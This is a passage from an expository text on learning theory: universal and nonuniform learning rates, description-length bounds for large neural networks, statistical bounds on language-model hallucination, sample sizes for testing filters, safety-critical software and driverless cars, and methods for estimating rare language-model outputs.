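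Arbitrarily slow rates occur when the opponent can play a stronger game. It names one input in the first round, two in the second, three in the third, and so on, and in each round it can give the group any combination of labels. The corresponding structure is called a VC-Littlestone (VCL) tree because the groups are shattered sets of growing size. Filters with unlimited score bands have an infinite VCL tree, since extra bands can always accommodate another group of scores. Classes with an infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite VCL tree have the linear rate.

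A class with infinite VC dimension can still be learned quickly. Suppose the company has infinitely many customers, customer k can send k different requests, and all harmful requests come from one customer. The class of possible filters shatters the k requests of every customer k, so it has infinite VC dimension and no PAC guarantee. But the first harmful request identifies the customer and leaves only finitely many filters, so the rate is exponential. The constants can still make that rate useless in practice. If all traffic comes from one customer and is spread evenly over a million possible requests, 1,000 examples help as little in the worst case as they did for the twenty-feature filter.

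ERM may fail to achieve these rates. In a modified version of the example, customer k has 2^k possible requests, and every filter in H must flag at least half of some customer's requests. If all traffic is harmless, a filter that flags only requests from a customer with little traffic has almost no risk. But a badly chosen version of ERM can keep selecting filters that flag customers who are rare enough to be missing from the sample but common enough to noticeably affect the risk, which then falls arbitrarily slowly. Other learners still have an exponential rate on this class. *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* (2024) shows that ERM has four possible rates in the realizable case instead of three.

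The same trees also determine the learning rate when labels are noisy. Hanneke and Moran (2026), in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, proved that the excess risk over the best filter in H falls exponentially for finite classes, and almost exponentially for infinite classes without an infinite Littlestone tree. With an infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite VCL tree, it falls faster than 1/√m, though possibly only slightly. With an infinite VCL tree, it can again fall arbitrarily slowly. Hanneke and Xu (2025), in *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning*, found that the rate for ERM in this setting depends on the VC dimension instead. ERM can be arbitrarily slow on every class of infinite VC dimension, including the class with a single harmful customer.

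Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel (2026), in *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation*, study whether one learner can be fast on each fixed distribution and also have the best possible worst case when the loss is the squared distance between prediction and label. With M candidate predictors, ERM finds the best one exponentially fast on each distribution, but its worst-case excess risk is of order √(ln M / m), whereas averaging several candidates can achieve ln M / m. They prove that Q-aggregation, a particular way of averaging, has both advantages for finite classes. For countably infinite classes, a learner that is exponentially fast on every distribution can't also have the best possible worst case.

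### When the sample size depends on the correct filter

Nonuniform learnability, which Benedek and Itai introduced in 1988, relaxes the PAC guarantee only by letting the sample size depend on which filter in H is correct. That sample size must still work for every distribution of inputs. Benedek and Itai proved that a class is learnable in this sense exactly when it is a countable union of classes of finite VC dimension.

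The filters with no limit on the number of score bands form such a union, because those with at most s bands have a VC dimension of 2s. The learner does not need to know s, because it can return a filter that fits the sample with the fewest bands. This is an example of what Vapnik and Chervonenkis called structural risk minimization. If the correct filter has s bands, the returned filter has at most s, so the formula of Blumer and colleagues for classes of finite VC dimension applies. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, it gives about 16,600 examples per band, or about 50,000 for three bands and 1.7 million for a hundred.

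The learner is the same in both cases, but the company cannot know in advance how many examples will be enough to guarantee a given risk, because the number of bands is part of what it wants to learn. It can still bound the risk after collecting the data. Suppose it collects 50,000 examples and three bands fit them all. The company can apply the formula to every possible number of bands at once by dividing δ among them, with a share of δ/(s(s + 1)) for s bands. The three-band filter then has a risk of at most 0.01 at 95 per cent confidence, even if the correct filter has a hundred bands.

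This class is nonuniformly learnable, yet its universal rates are arbitrarily slow. The slow rates occur on distributions whose correct labels need infinitely many bands. Filters in H approximate these labels as closely as desired, but none matches them, so the nonuniform guarantee does not cover these distributions. Other classes have an exponential universal rate but are not nonuniformly learnable, so neither property implies the other.

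Brukhim, Hanneke and colleagues (2026), in *Marginal-Nonuniform Multiclass Learning*, compare four kinds of guarantee that differ only in the order of their quantifiers, and so in what the sample size may depend on:

| Guarantee | Sample size may depend on | Two-label classes with a fixed rate |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (PAC) | Neither the inputs' distribution nor the correct filter | Finite VC dimension |
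| Nonuniform | The correct filter | Countable unions of classes of finite VC dimension |
| Marginal-nonuniform | How often each input occurs | Finite VC dimension |
| Universal | Both | No infinite VCL tree |

A universal guarantee may be of little use for deciding in advance how much data to collect, because its bound can depend on the rule the learner is trying to find. The marginal-nonuniform guarantee suits an organisation that collects data before it has fixed the task, such as a medical centre that stores X-ray images and decides later which disease to detect, or a company with years of unlabelled chat logs. For tasks with two labels, however, this guarantee covers no more classes at a fixed rate than the PAC guarantee does. If H has infinite VC dimension, learning can be arbitrarily slow on some distribution of inputs, even for a learner that knows that distribution exactly. When the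 number of possible labels is unlimited, the guarantee can cover more classes than PAC. Brukhim and colleagues found classes that are not PAC learnable but have an exponential rate under the marginal-nonuniform guarantee.

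## Why large models often need less data than the worst case, and where they do not

The lower bounds so far apply to a learner that has to succeed on every task a class allows. A company has only one task, and anything it can safely assume about that task may reduce the data it needs. Assuming that similar requests have similar labels may hardly reduce it, while merely preferring short rules can reduce it a great deal.

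### Smooth labels

Suppose n scores between 0 and 1 describe each request, so that a request is a point in an n-dimensional cube. Let η(x) be the probability that a request at point x is harmful. The labels are c-Lipschitz, a standard way of saying that they are smooth, if for any two points

|η(x) − η(x′)| ≤ c × (distance between x and x′).

With c = 3, a certainly harmful request and a certainly harmless one must be at least a third of a unit apart.

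Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove that smoothness is not enough to avoid the no-free-lunch theorem. A grid with spacing 1/c over the cube has (c + 1)^n points. These points are at least 1/c apart, so any labeling of them satisfies the smoothness condition, and the theorem applies to the grid. Therefore, for every learner and every sample size up to (c + 1)^n/2, there is a smooth distribution with a perfect predictor on which the learner's expected risk is at least 1/4.

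With one score and c = 3, the grid has four points and the bound is only two examples. With 20 scores and the same c, the grid has about 1.1 trillion points and the bound is about 550 billion examples. At c = 1, the grid points are the 2^20 corners of the cube. These are the same yes/no strings as before, so assuming this degree of smoothness gives the company no new information about them.

The nearest-neighbour rule shows the same growth from the other side. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David bound its expected risk by twice the Bayes risk plus

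4c√n × m^(−1/(n+1)).

The proof cuts the cube into small boxes and counts how many the sample misses. According to the formula with c = 3, bringing the added term down to 0.05 takes 57,600 examples with one score, about 39 million with two, and more than 10^63 with twenty. Statisticians call this growth the curse of dimensionality.

A company may know more about its traffic than about its labels. *A Distributional-Lifting Theorem for PAC Learning* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2025) shows how to extend a learner that works only on simple traffic, such as traffic whose features are independent of one another. If a tree of yes/no questions, k questions deep, would split the real traffic into parts that are each simple in this sense, the learner can be extended to all of the traffic. The extended learner uses a number of examples that grows exponentially with k but only polynomially with the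 number of features. Each part needs its own examples, and a tree three questions deep creates up to eight parts, while one ten questions deep creates up to 1,024.

The company does not have to know the right questions. Blanc and colleagues prove that, in general, these can't be found from random examples alone, so their method searches for a tree on which the limited learner does well. It judges each candidate tree by its errors on a separate sample. The benefit is mostly in computing time, which the VC dimension does not measure.

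### Short descriptions

Instead of ruling out filters, the company can rank them. Suppose it fixes a language in which every filter has a description in bits, and no complete description is the beginning of another. If somebody tosses a fair coin until the tosses spell out a description, the probability of getting filter h is 2^(−|h|), where |h| is the length of its description. The probabilities of different outcomes add up to at most 1, so

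Σ_h 2^(−|h|) ≤ 1.

This is Kraft's inequality, and it lets us repeat the earlier proof for finite classes without giving every filter equal treatment. We give filter h a share δ × 2^(−|h|) of the permitted failure probability. A filter whose risk exceeds ε_h labels all m examples correctly with probability at most e^(−ε_h m), and this equals its share if

ε_h = (|h| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

The shares add up to at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore, every filter that makes no errors on the sample has a risk of at most its own ε_h. For filters that make some errors, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use Hoeffding's inequality in the same way and get

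L_D(h) ≤ L_S(h) + √((|h| + ln(2/δ)) / (2m)),

where L_S(h) is the error rate on the sample.

A rule for the filter with 20 yes/no features can be written in a language whose first bit marks it as either an "and" rule or a complete table of labels. An "and" rule is a list of conditions followed by an end marker. There are 40 possible conditions, so each symbol, including the end marker, takes six bits, and a rule with three conditions takes 25 bits in all. A complete table takes 1,048,577 bits. If a three-condition rule fits 2,033 examples without error, its risk is at most 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence. A table must fit about 72.7 million examples without error for the same guarantee.

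This language covers every filter, so the company has not excluded any task. The no-free-lunch theorem still holds, because by Kraft's inequality at most 2^1,000 of the 2^1,048,576 filters can have descriptions of 1,000 bits or fewer. On nearly all labellings, the company would find no short filter that fits, and the formula would give a worthless bound. The company would know this after training, because the guarantee depends on the filter the learner finds, as the earlier one for score bands did.

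The description language can be arbitrary, even one in which ugly rules are short. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David point out that one could give a favoured predictor a description of length 3 and its rival one of length 100,000, and the theorem would still hold. As with the 1,000 candidate filters, the company only has to choose the language before it sees the sample. A short description supports a guarantee because it reflects that earlier commitment.

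### Seven billion weights and a few thousand examples

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums, with a simple non-linear function applied between layers. In a piecewise-linear network, that function consists of straight pieces. The most common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. In *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017), the main result is that the largest VC dimension of such networks with W weights and L layers lies between constant multiples of

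W L log(W/L) and W L log W.

The lower bound comes from a network that works as a lookup table. Each of n inputs switches on a different feature, and the weight of that feature stores the input's label. Bartlett and colleagues need only 34 more weights to read out the label, so a network with n + 34 weights can shatter n inputs. To get the factor L as well, they store many labels in the binary digits of a single weight and use the later layers to extract the right digit for each input.

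A network with 7 billion weights can have a VC dimension d of about 7 billion. For ε = 0.05, the lower bound of Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, (d − 1)/(32ε), is then about 4.4 billion labelled examples. Yet developers regularly adapt networks of this size to a new task with a few thousand labelled examples.

The bound applies to guarantees that cover every labelling the network can represent. Its worst case has 7 billion inputs, nearly all of them rare, whose labels are unrelated to one another. A network trained on a few thousand examples would fail on those inputs. But the bound sets no minimum for a particular task whose labels follow a pattern.

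Most networks that learn from a few thousand examples have already learned from a great deal of other text, in a stage called pretraining. If the pretrained weights were fixed before the company drew its sample, the description-length bound needs to count only the bits that describe changes to them. If those changes take 1,000 bits and the adapted filter makes no errors on 10,000 examples, its risk is at most 0.07 with 95 per cent confidence. If the company had to describe all 7 billion weights at 16 bits each, it would need about 1.6 trillion examples to guarantee a risk of at most 0.05. The 1,000-bit calculation fails if the company's examples were already in the pretraining text, because the pretrained weights would then depend on the sample.

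Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives the same kind of bound for pretrained models themselves. One trains a model with any method, measures its average loss on the training data, compresses the model, and puts the size of the compressed file into the formula. If C is that size in bits and the loss lies between 0 and 1, the bound adds roughly

√(C ln 2 / (2m))

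to the training loss. Wilson reports that such bounds are non-vacuous, meaning better than what one would know without any data, for models with millions and even billions of weights.

A model with 7 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 14 gigabytes. With a trillion independent predictions, the added term is about 0.20, and storing each weight in 4 bits halves it. But words in the same document are not independent. If only a billion documents count as separate examples, the term for the uncompressed model is about 6.2, which is useless for a loss that cannot exceed 1. Getting back to 0.20 would require compressing the model to about 14 megabytes, a thousandth of its size. Published bounds for language models use more refined methods to handle dependence between words and a loss with no upper limit. They also concern how well the model predicts text of the kind it was trained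 on, and a model can predict text well but still make false statements.

### Is simplicity the explanation?

These bounds can certify a compressible model, but they don't explain why training so often finds one that also fits the data. Goldblum and colleagues think that real data tend to have simple structure and that neural networks are biased toward it. Wilson agrees, and adds that this bias need not exclude any solution. He calls this a soft inductive bias and illustrates it with polynomials. An ordinary polynomial of order 15 easily overfits a small sample. Wilson penalized the higher-order terms more heavily, so that the fit would use them only if they were needed to fit the data. Averaged over 100 fits, the penalized polynomial did at least as well as both an ordinary one of order 15 and one of order 2 at every sample size, on both simple and complicated curves.

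The same approach explains a result that had seemed peculiar to neural networks. They can memorize randomly assigned labels perfectly, yet still do well on new cases when the labels are real. Wilson gives the example of a polynomial of order 150 with a similar penalty. It passes through every point when the data are pure noise, but gives a reasonable curve when the data have a pattern. A learner's capacity to fit noise is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave on data with a pattern.

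Networks have no explicit penalty on complicated rules, but most training methods keep the weights small, a practice called weight decay. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, connects the two. The Kolmogorov complexity K of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it. For networks that apply the same layers repeatedly and store each weight with fixed precision, Musat proves that the smallest total weight needed to compute a function approaches

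K / log₂ K

as K grows, if one measures weight in units of the smallest value a weight can take. A function whose shortest program has a million bits would need about 50,000 such units. The theorem concerns the best possible network, though, and ordinary training may never find it.

A preference for simple rules is still an assumption about the world. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, argue that the standard theory cannot justify it. Suppose a function on the numbers 0 to 18 maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, with arithmetic that wraps around after 18. The obvious guess is f(x) = x. But

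f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

fits equally well and predicts 9 for x = 0. Each function belongs to some class of only 361 members, so counting hypotheses gives no reason to prefer the first.

Ebtekar and colleagues argue that the past success of simple rules does not by itself justify preferring them, because learning which assumptions work is itself a learning problem, to which the no-free-lunch theorem applies again. They extend this argument to evolution with a toy population in which each creature computes a fixed function and survives a day only if its answer is right. If the first generation contains all functions in equal numbers, the survivors of three days do no better than chance on the fourth. So natural selection can spread a useful bias only if that bias was already more common than chance would make it.

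Ebtekar and colleagues base their own proposal on Solomonoff induction, which mixes the predictions of all computer programs and gives a program of length k a weight of about 2^(−k). The mixture assigns any sequence at least 2^(−k) times the probability that the program assigns to it. Log loss measures in bits how surprising each outcome was, so the mixture's total log loss exceeds that program's by at most k bits, however long the sequence. To keep k small for methods that draw on existing knowledge, they measure length relative to an "information vantage point", which is everything the predictor can already look up. For example, the title *Hamlet* is enough to specify the play's full text to somebody who has a copy. On this view, the pretrained weights in the earlier calculation are part of the company's vantage point.

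Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, doubts that this amounts to a universal method. No program can compute the full mixture, and for any computable predictor, Putnam's construction gives a computable sequence that the predictor never learns. Ebtekar and colleagues accept that their ideal is not computable, and offer it as a limit that real systems may approach. Whether current AI systems approach it is an empirical question, and Ebtekar and colleagues call the evidence they cite preliminary.

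A more basic objection is that this may not be Occam's razor at all. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) argues that classical theory proves something about simple classes of models, whereas the newer accounts appeal to the simplicity of a single model, such as its small weights or short description. According to the paper, no theorem connects that kind of simplicity with good performance on new cases, so calling it Occam's razor makes a substantial assumption look like an established principle.

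The description-length bound gives a guarantee for a single predictor, but it does not by itself explain why large models often need less data than the worst case. It holds whichever description language is chosen, and so for any ranking of predictors fixed in advance. The explanation depends on the further claim that the predictors networks rank highly are also the ones that fit real tasks. That claim is plausible and has a good record, but it could be true of homework questions and false of attempted fraud, and the company can find out only by looking at its own data.

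Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, show how the preference can mislead. They treat a learner as trying to minimize the number of bits needed to describe its rule plus the bits needed to correct the rule's predictions on the sample. The first cost is fixed and the second grows with the sample size N. Suppose a filter can rely on three kinds of evidence, with the following invented costs:

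| What the filter relies on | Bits to describe the rule | Extra bits per example | Cheapest when N is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a weapon is mentioned | 50 | 0.3 | below 9,750 |
| What the request asks for | 2,000 | 0.1 | 9,750 to 980,000 |
| Wording typical of each current customer | 100,000 | 0 | above 980,000 |

The learner prefers a crude shortcut when it has little data, but with a great deal it can learn complicated details that predict the labels in this traffic and might not do so elsewhere. Marty and colleagues tested the theory by training networks to tell small digits from large ones in handwritten images. The digit's colour was an easy but unreliable clue, while a set of watermarks was more informative but took many bits to learn. As the sample grew, the networks switched clues in the order the theory predicted. The preference for simplicity thus reduced the data needed in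 these experiments, but it did not always lead to the rule a person would have wanted.

### Facts that no pattern predicts

When something has no short description, a large model is as badly off as any other learner. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, studied arbitrary facts, such as what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use birthdays, which can't be inferred from a person's name or from other people's birthdays. In May 2025, they asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

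Both papers concern base models, which have only been pretrained. A base model is a probability distribution over text, trained to match the distribution its training text came from. The results relate how often the model makes false statements to the share of facts that occur exactly once in training.

To see where that share comes from, suppose the training text consists of n true statements of the form "this person was born on this date", drawn independently from the same distribution. A statement chosen at random from the text differs from the other n − 1 exactly when it occurs only once. The expected share of statements that occur once is therefore the probability that a fresh statement is new after n − 1 others. This share is the Good–Turing estimate, and for large n it is close to the true probability of meeting a new fact, whatever the distribution.

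If each of the n statements in a text is about one of K people, chosen uniformly at random, the expected share of people missing from the text is (1 − 1/K)^n, the same factor as in the no-free-lunch bound. With a million people and 1.6 million statements, about 20 per cent are missing.

Kalai and colleagues then turn the model into a classifier that separates the set V of valid statements from the set E of errors. The classifier accepts a statement if the model's probability for it is above 1/|E|. They test it on an equal mixture of real statements and random errors. Let r be the classifier's risk, and let γ be the difference between the total probability of the accepted statements under the model and in real text.

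The classifier can make two kinds of mistake, and each forces the model to generate errors. If it accepts some false statements, the model gives each of them a probability above 1/|E|, so it generates them at a rate at least equal to their share of E. If it rejects some true statements, real text contains rejected statements at a certain rate, and the model must produce rejected statements at the same rate, give or take γ. The true ones among them can account for at most |V|/|E| of that, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, and the rest must be false. Adding the two together gives

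error rate of the model ≥ 2r − |V|/|E| − γ.

For birthdays, we can work out r with the earlier pairing argument in a slightly different form. Let u be the share of people who are missing from the training text. For such a person, any of the 365 dates could be the true one, and the training text would look the same. If the classifier accepts a fraction a of the dates, it rejects the true one with probability 1 − a and accepts a random false one with probability a. Half of the test statements are true and half are false, so its average risk on these people is 1/2 whatever a is. Overall, r is at least u/2. There are 364 wrong dates for each right one, which gives

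error rate of the model ≥ u − 1/364 − γ.

If u is 20 per cent and γ is close to zero, on average at least 19.7 per cent of the birthdays the model generates are wrong. A better network design cannot change this, because the proof does not depend on the design.

Kalai and Vempala had proved a related bound by a different route. They group together all statements that the model generates equally often and call the model calibrated if each group has the same total probability under the model as in real text. Such a model cannot give zero probability to everything it has not seen, since real text will contain some of it. *Innovation* (2026) proves this step separately, and shows that under similar conditions a fixed fraction of the probability that a model gives to unseen statements must fall on false ones. With 99 per cent confidence, the bound of Kalai and Vempala is

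error rate ≥ (share seen once) − miscalibration − 300|F|/|H| − 7/√n,

where F is the set of facts and H the set of plausible falsehoods. For invented citations, H is so much larger than F that the third term vanishes. For birthdays it is 300/364, or about 0.82, which leaves nothing of the bound. The newer argument is therefore a real improvement for facts with a limited number of possible answers.

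Kalai and Vempala mostly make assumptions that simplify the model's task. They assume that the training text contains no falsehoods, the world does not change, and the statements are independent draws. They also assume that each document contains at most one arbitrary fact and that no unseen statement is much more likely than the others. The result depends most on this last condition. If some people eat the same lunch every day, a model can learn the habit, and their lunches are no longer arbitrary.

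The results do not cover every kind of false statement. Arithmetic follows rules, so a model can get sums right that it has never seen. Kalai and colleagues also report that several models miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK". Missing data cannot be the reason, because anybody can work out the answer from the word itself. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to invent references to published articles, since most articles are mentioned in many places. They suggest that the model may lack the capacity to store so many titles. If so, letting it consult a database, even one built only from its training text, would help.

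A larger corpus may not help much with arbitrary facts, because it adds new people and events along with further mentions of old ones. In many natural collections, the share of items that occur only once stays roughly constant as the collection grows. Kalai and Vempala imagine that half of all posts about somebody's lunch contain a fact that appears nowhere else. A calibrated model would then be wrong about roughly half of the lunches it described.

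### When the model may decline to answer

A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does one that only repeats true sentences from its training text. The bound permits this because both are poor models of how people write, so they are badly calibrated and the term γ is large. The theorem shows that a model with incomplete knowledge cannot both match the distribution of text and avoid false statements, not that false statements are inevitable.

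Pretraining strongly favors calibration in base models, because if a model's probabilities are systematically too high or too low, a simple adjustment lowers its loss. Kalai and colleagues extend their bound to questions and to training text in which some answers are "I don't know". Those answers don't remove the problem, because a base model learns how often the writers admitted ignorance, and the writers may have known things the model hasn't learned.

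Later training can change a model's calibration. Kalai and Vempala reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on a multiple-choice exam, where its stated probabilities matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and much less closely afterwards. They interpret this as an expected consequence of reducing false statements, though an exam tests a different kind of calibration from the one in their theorem. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the trade-off directly by making models overconfident about facts they had learned well. The models became less calibrated and produced fewer false statements, as the bound allows.

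Whether a model learns to abstain depends on how its developers score it. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for an error or an admission of ignorance, so a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, more than the model would get by abstaining. In a talk with the same title as the paper, Vempala proposes a score of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for expressing uncertainty and a negative score for an error. If an error loses one point, the birthday guess loses about 0.99 points on average, and answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50 per cent likely to be right. If an error loses nine points, that threshold is 90 per cent.

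A model that abstains when it doesn't know a birthday avoids giving a false one, but in the example with a million people it would still have no answer for 200,000 of them. It could get those birthdays only from a source outside its training text.

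## How much data it takes to test a trained model

A company that cannot justify any assumption about its traffic can still train a filter h and then test it on n labelled requests drawn independently from D and not used in training. The filter gets each request wrong with probability L_D(h), independently of the others, so the number of errors has the same distribution as the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. This is true for every distribution D and every method of training h. The number of test requests needed does not depend on the VC dimension d, because the company is testing only one predictor and need not add up the chances that other members of H pass by luck.

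If the filter's risk is above ε, the probability that it makes no errors is less than (1 − ε)^n. To keep this at or below δ, the company needs

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − ε)),

which is close to ln(1/δ)/ε when ε is small. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, n is 299. If the filter with 20 yes/no features labels 299 fresh requests correctly, the company can state with 95 per cent confidence that its risk is at most 1 per cent. To promise even a risk below 1/8 in advance, without assumptions, a learner needed more than half a million examples.

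This does not contradict the no-free-lunch theorem, because a filter that does badly on the opponent's traffic will very probably fail the test. The test does not guarantee that training will produce a good filter, and a company whose filter fails still has no good filter. The result also applies only to the distribution that the test requests came from.

The test rejects a bad filter at least 95 per cent of the time, but most of the filters that pass can still be bad. Suppose one in every hundred filters the company trains is perfect, and the other 99 have a risk just above 1 per cent. About five of those 99 will pass by luck, along with the perfect one.

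### What rarer failures and observed failures cost

For small ε, a clean test at 95 per cent confidence takes about 3/ε examples. If the filter makes some errors, the company can still bound its risk, but it needs a longer test:

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed with no failures | With one failure | With five failures | Duration of the clean test at one per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
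| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 1,049 | 5 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 10,500 | 50 minutes |
| 1 in a million | about 3.0 million | about 4.7 million | about 10.5 million | 35 days |
| 1 in a billion | about 3.0 billion | about 4.7 billion | about 10.5 billion | 95 years |

The company must choose its column before it starts testing. If it plans for 299 tests with no errors but extends the run to 473 whenever it sees one error, a filter with a risk of 1 per cent passes with probability 0.076 instead of 0.05. A short test also rejects many good filters. A filter with a risk of 0.5 per cent, half the permitted level, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 tests without an error.

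When errors are common, the company will want to estimate the risk rather than just rule out a high one. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,400 examples are enough to estimate any filter's risk to within 0.01 at 95 per cent confidence. The sample size is of order 1/ε², as in agnostic learning, but it still does not depend on d.

No black-box test, meaning one that only runs the filter and checks its answers, can do much better than order 1/ε. Take any test that makes n checks and approves a perfect filter with probability q. Now replace the perfect filter with one that is wrong on a random fraction ε of a very large number of equally common inputs. Even if the tester chooses which inputs to check, all n checks miss the errors with probability of about (1 − ε)^n. The tester has then seen exactly what a perfect filter would have produced, so it approves the bad filter with probability of at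 least about q(1 − ε)^n. Keeping this below δ requires

n ≥ ln(q/δ)/ε, approximately.

If the test always approves perfect filters, q is 1 and this reduces to the zero-failure rule. A claim that a system fails once in a billion uses therefore requires billions of tests, knowledge of how it works inside, or an assumption.

### Choosing, reusing and retesting

The calculation holds only if the company fixed the filter before seeing the test results. If it tests several filters on the same examples and keeps one that makes no errors, each bad filter has a chance to pass by luck. Choosing a filter by its test results is a form of learning, so the realizable formula for finite classes applies. At ε = 0.01, choosing among ten filters takes about 530 examples, and choosing among 1,000 takes about 990. The company could instead choose a filter with one sample and test only that filter on 299 fresh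 requests.

Reusing a test set takes more examples when the engineers see each result and use it to adjust the next filter. Suppose they go through ten versions. If they learn only that each version failed, and stop at the first one that passes, they can end up testing only ten different filters, and 530 examples are enough. If they also learn one yes/no fact about each result, such as whether the error rate went down, they could end up testing any of up to 1,023 filters, which takes about 990 examples. If they see the exact number of errors each time, the same calculation gives about 8,400. Ten separate test sets of 528 would give the same joint confidence with 5,280 examples in total. These are worst-case counts, and reuse may do little harm if the engineers do not tailor their changes to the particular test examples.

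Each update creates a new filter, and the old test result does not apply to it. Testing weekly updates with 299 fresh labels per version takes about 15,500 labels a year. If the company wants 95 per cent confidence that all 52 versions are good, it needs 692 labels per version, or about 36,000 a year. It can use fewer when an update changes little, because the new filter's risk is at most the old filter's risk plus the fraction of requests on which the two disagree, and measuring disagreement takes no labels. If both versions agree on 2,995 logged requests, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the update added at most 0.1 percentage points to the risk. This helps much less when the company is trying to rule out a failure rate of one in a billion, because the comparison then takes billions of unlabelled requests.

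### Aircraft software and driverless cars

The same problem arises in testing safety-critical software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examined flight-control software that must fail with a probability of at most 10^-9 on a ten-hour mission. If each input causes a failure with probability p, a mission with n inputs fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. The target implies an average of about 10^10 hours between failures, which is about 1.14 million years of testing with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the software meets the target would require a test with no failures that lasts about three times as long.

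Extrapolating from the bugs engineers have already fixed does not make the testing practical. Butler and Finelli used data on a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as testers removed bugs one at a time. A straight line through the logarithms of these figures predicts that testers must remove 23 bugs to meet the target, which is about 3 × 10^-15 per input at ten inputs a second. Finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. The prediction also assumes that the trend continues while the failure probability falls by another eleven orders of magnitude.

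Redundancy does not solve the problem either. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, each version fails on one input in a million, and the system uses the majority output. If the versions fail independently, two fail together on only about three inputs in 10^12. At one input a second, the system then fails about once in 10^8 hours. But if the versions tend to fail on the same inputs, the probability of failure in an hour could be as high as 0.01. Showing that shared failures are rare enough takes as much testing as the original problem. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

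The number of inputs matters more here than the number of hours. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives only one input a day could meet the same target after 1.3 years of testing. Few real-time systems receive inputs that rarely, and somebody has to check whether each output is correct, which may take longer than producing it. Littlewood likewise concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that one can claim only relatively modest levels of reliability on scientific grounds.

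Cars have a less demanding target, since human drivers in the United States cause or suffer about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the zero-failure rule to this rate:

ln(20) / (1.09 × 10^-8) ≈ 275 million miles.

Driverless cars would have to cover that distance without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that their fatality rate is no higher than the human one. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. Estimating a rate near the human one to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles. Showing that the injury rate is no higher than the human one would take about 3.9 million injury-free miles, because injuries are much more common than deaths, at 77 reported per 100 million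 miles for human drivers.

Claims about injuries therefore become testable long before claims about deaths. Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's driverless taxis with human drivers in the same cities, over 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. The taxis had 85 per cent fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse, a statistically significant difference. That distance is too short to support a claim about deaths, because drivers with the average human fatality rate would have a 54 per cent chance of covering it without one. The comparison also pools miles from successive versions of the software, so it is better evidence about how Waymo develops and releases its cars than about any single version.

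### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Language models answer so many queries that a failure rate of one in a million matters. Several groups have tried to estimate such rates from much smaller samples, and each method relies on an assumption to make up for the missing data.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, worked with very small models, which allowed them to check their estimates. They fed each model random text from a specified distribution and estimated how often it would rank a particular token (a word or part of a word) as the most likely to come next. They chose tokens that ranked first with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5, which they measured by running the models on about 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs.

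One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from an altered distribution in which failures are more common, then corrects for the change. If the alteration makes an input 1,000 times as likely, a failure on that input counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is right on average as long as the altered distribution can still produce every failing input. But with a limited number of runs, the estimate may be zero if the search misses the inputs that cause most of the failures, so the method assumes that the search is good enough to find them.

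The other approach uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. Wu and Hilton split the activations from each run into two parts, one lying along a direction that favours the target token and the other containing the rest, then combined every first part with every second part. This produces about 4.3 billion artificial runs from 65,536 real ones, assuming the two parts are independent. Importance sampling was more accurate in these experiments, and both approaches beat plain sampling. But a search can fail where extrapolation works. If a model computed a cryptographic hash, which scrambles its input beyond practical reversal, nobody could find an input that gives a particular output, but treating the output as random would still give the right probability.

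Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same models and distributions. Their method reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones, just as multiplying six probabilities of one in ten gives one in a million. It repeatedly keeps the activations closest to producing the target token and makes small random changes to them, using a probability distribution fitted to ordinary activations to decide which changes are plausible. This distribution replaces the assumption that the two parts are independent, but in its standard form it still treats the individual coordinates as independent. Where the fit was poor, the method badly underestimated the probabilities of some of the rarest events.

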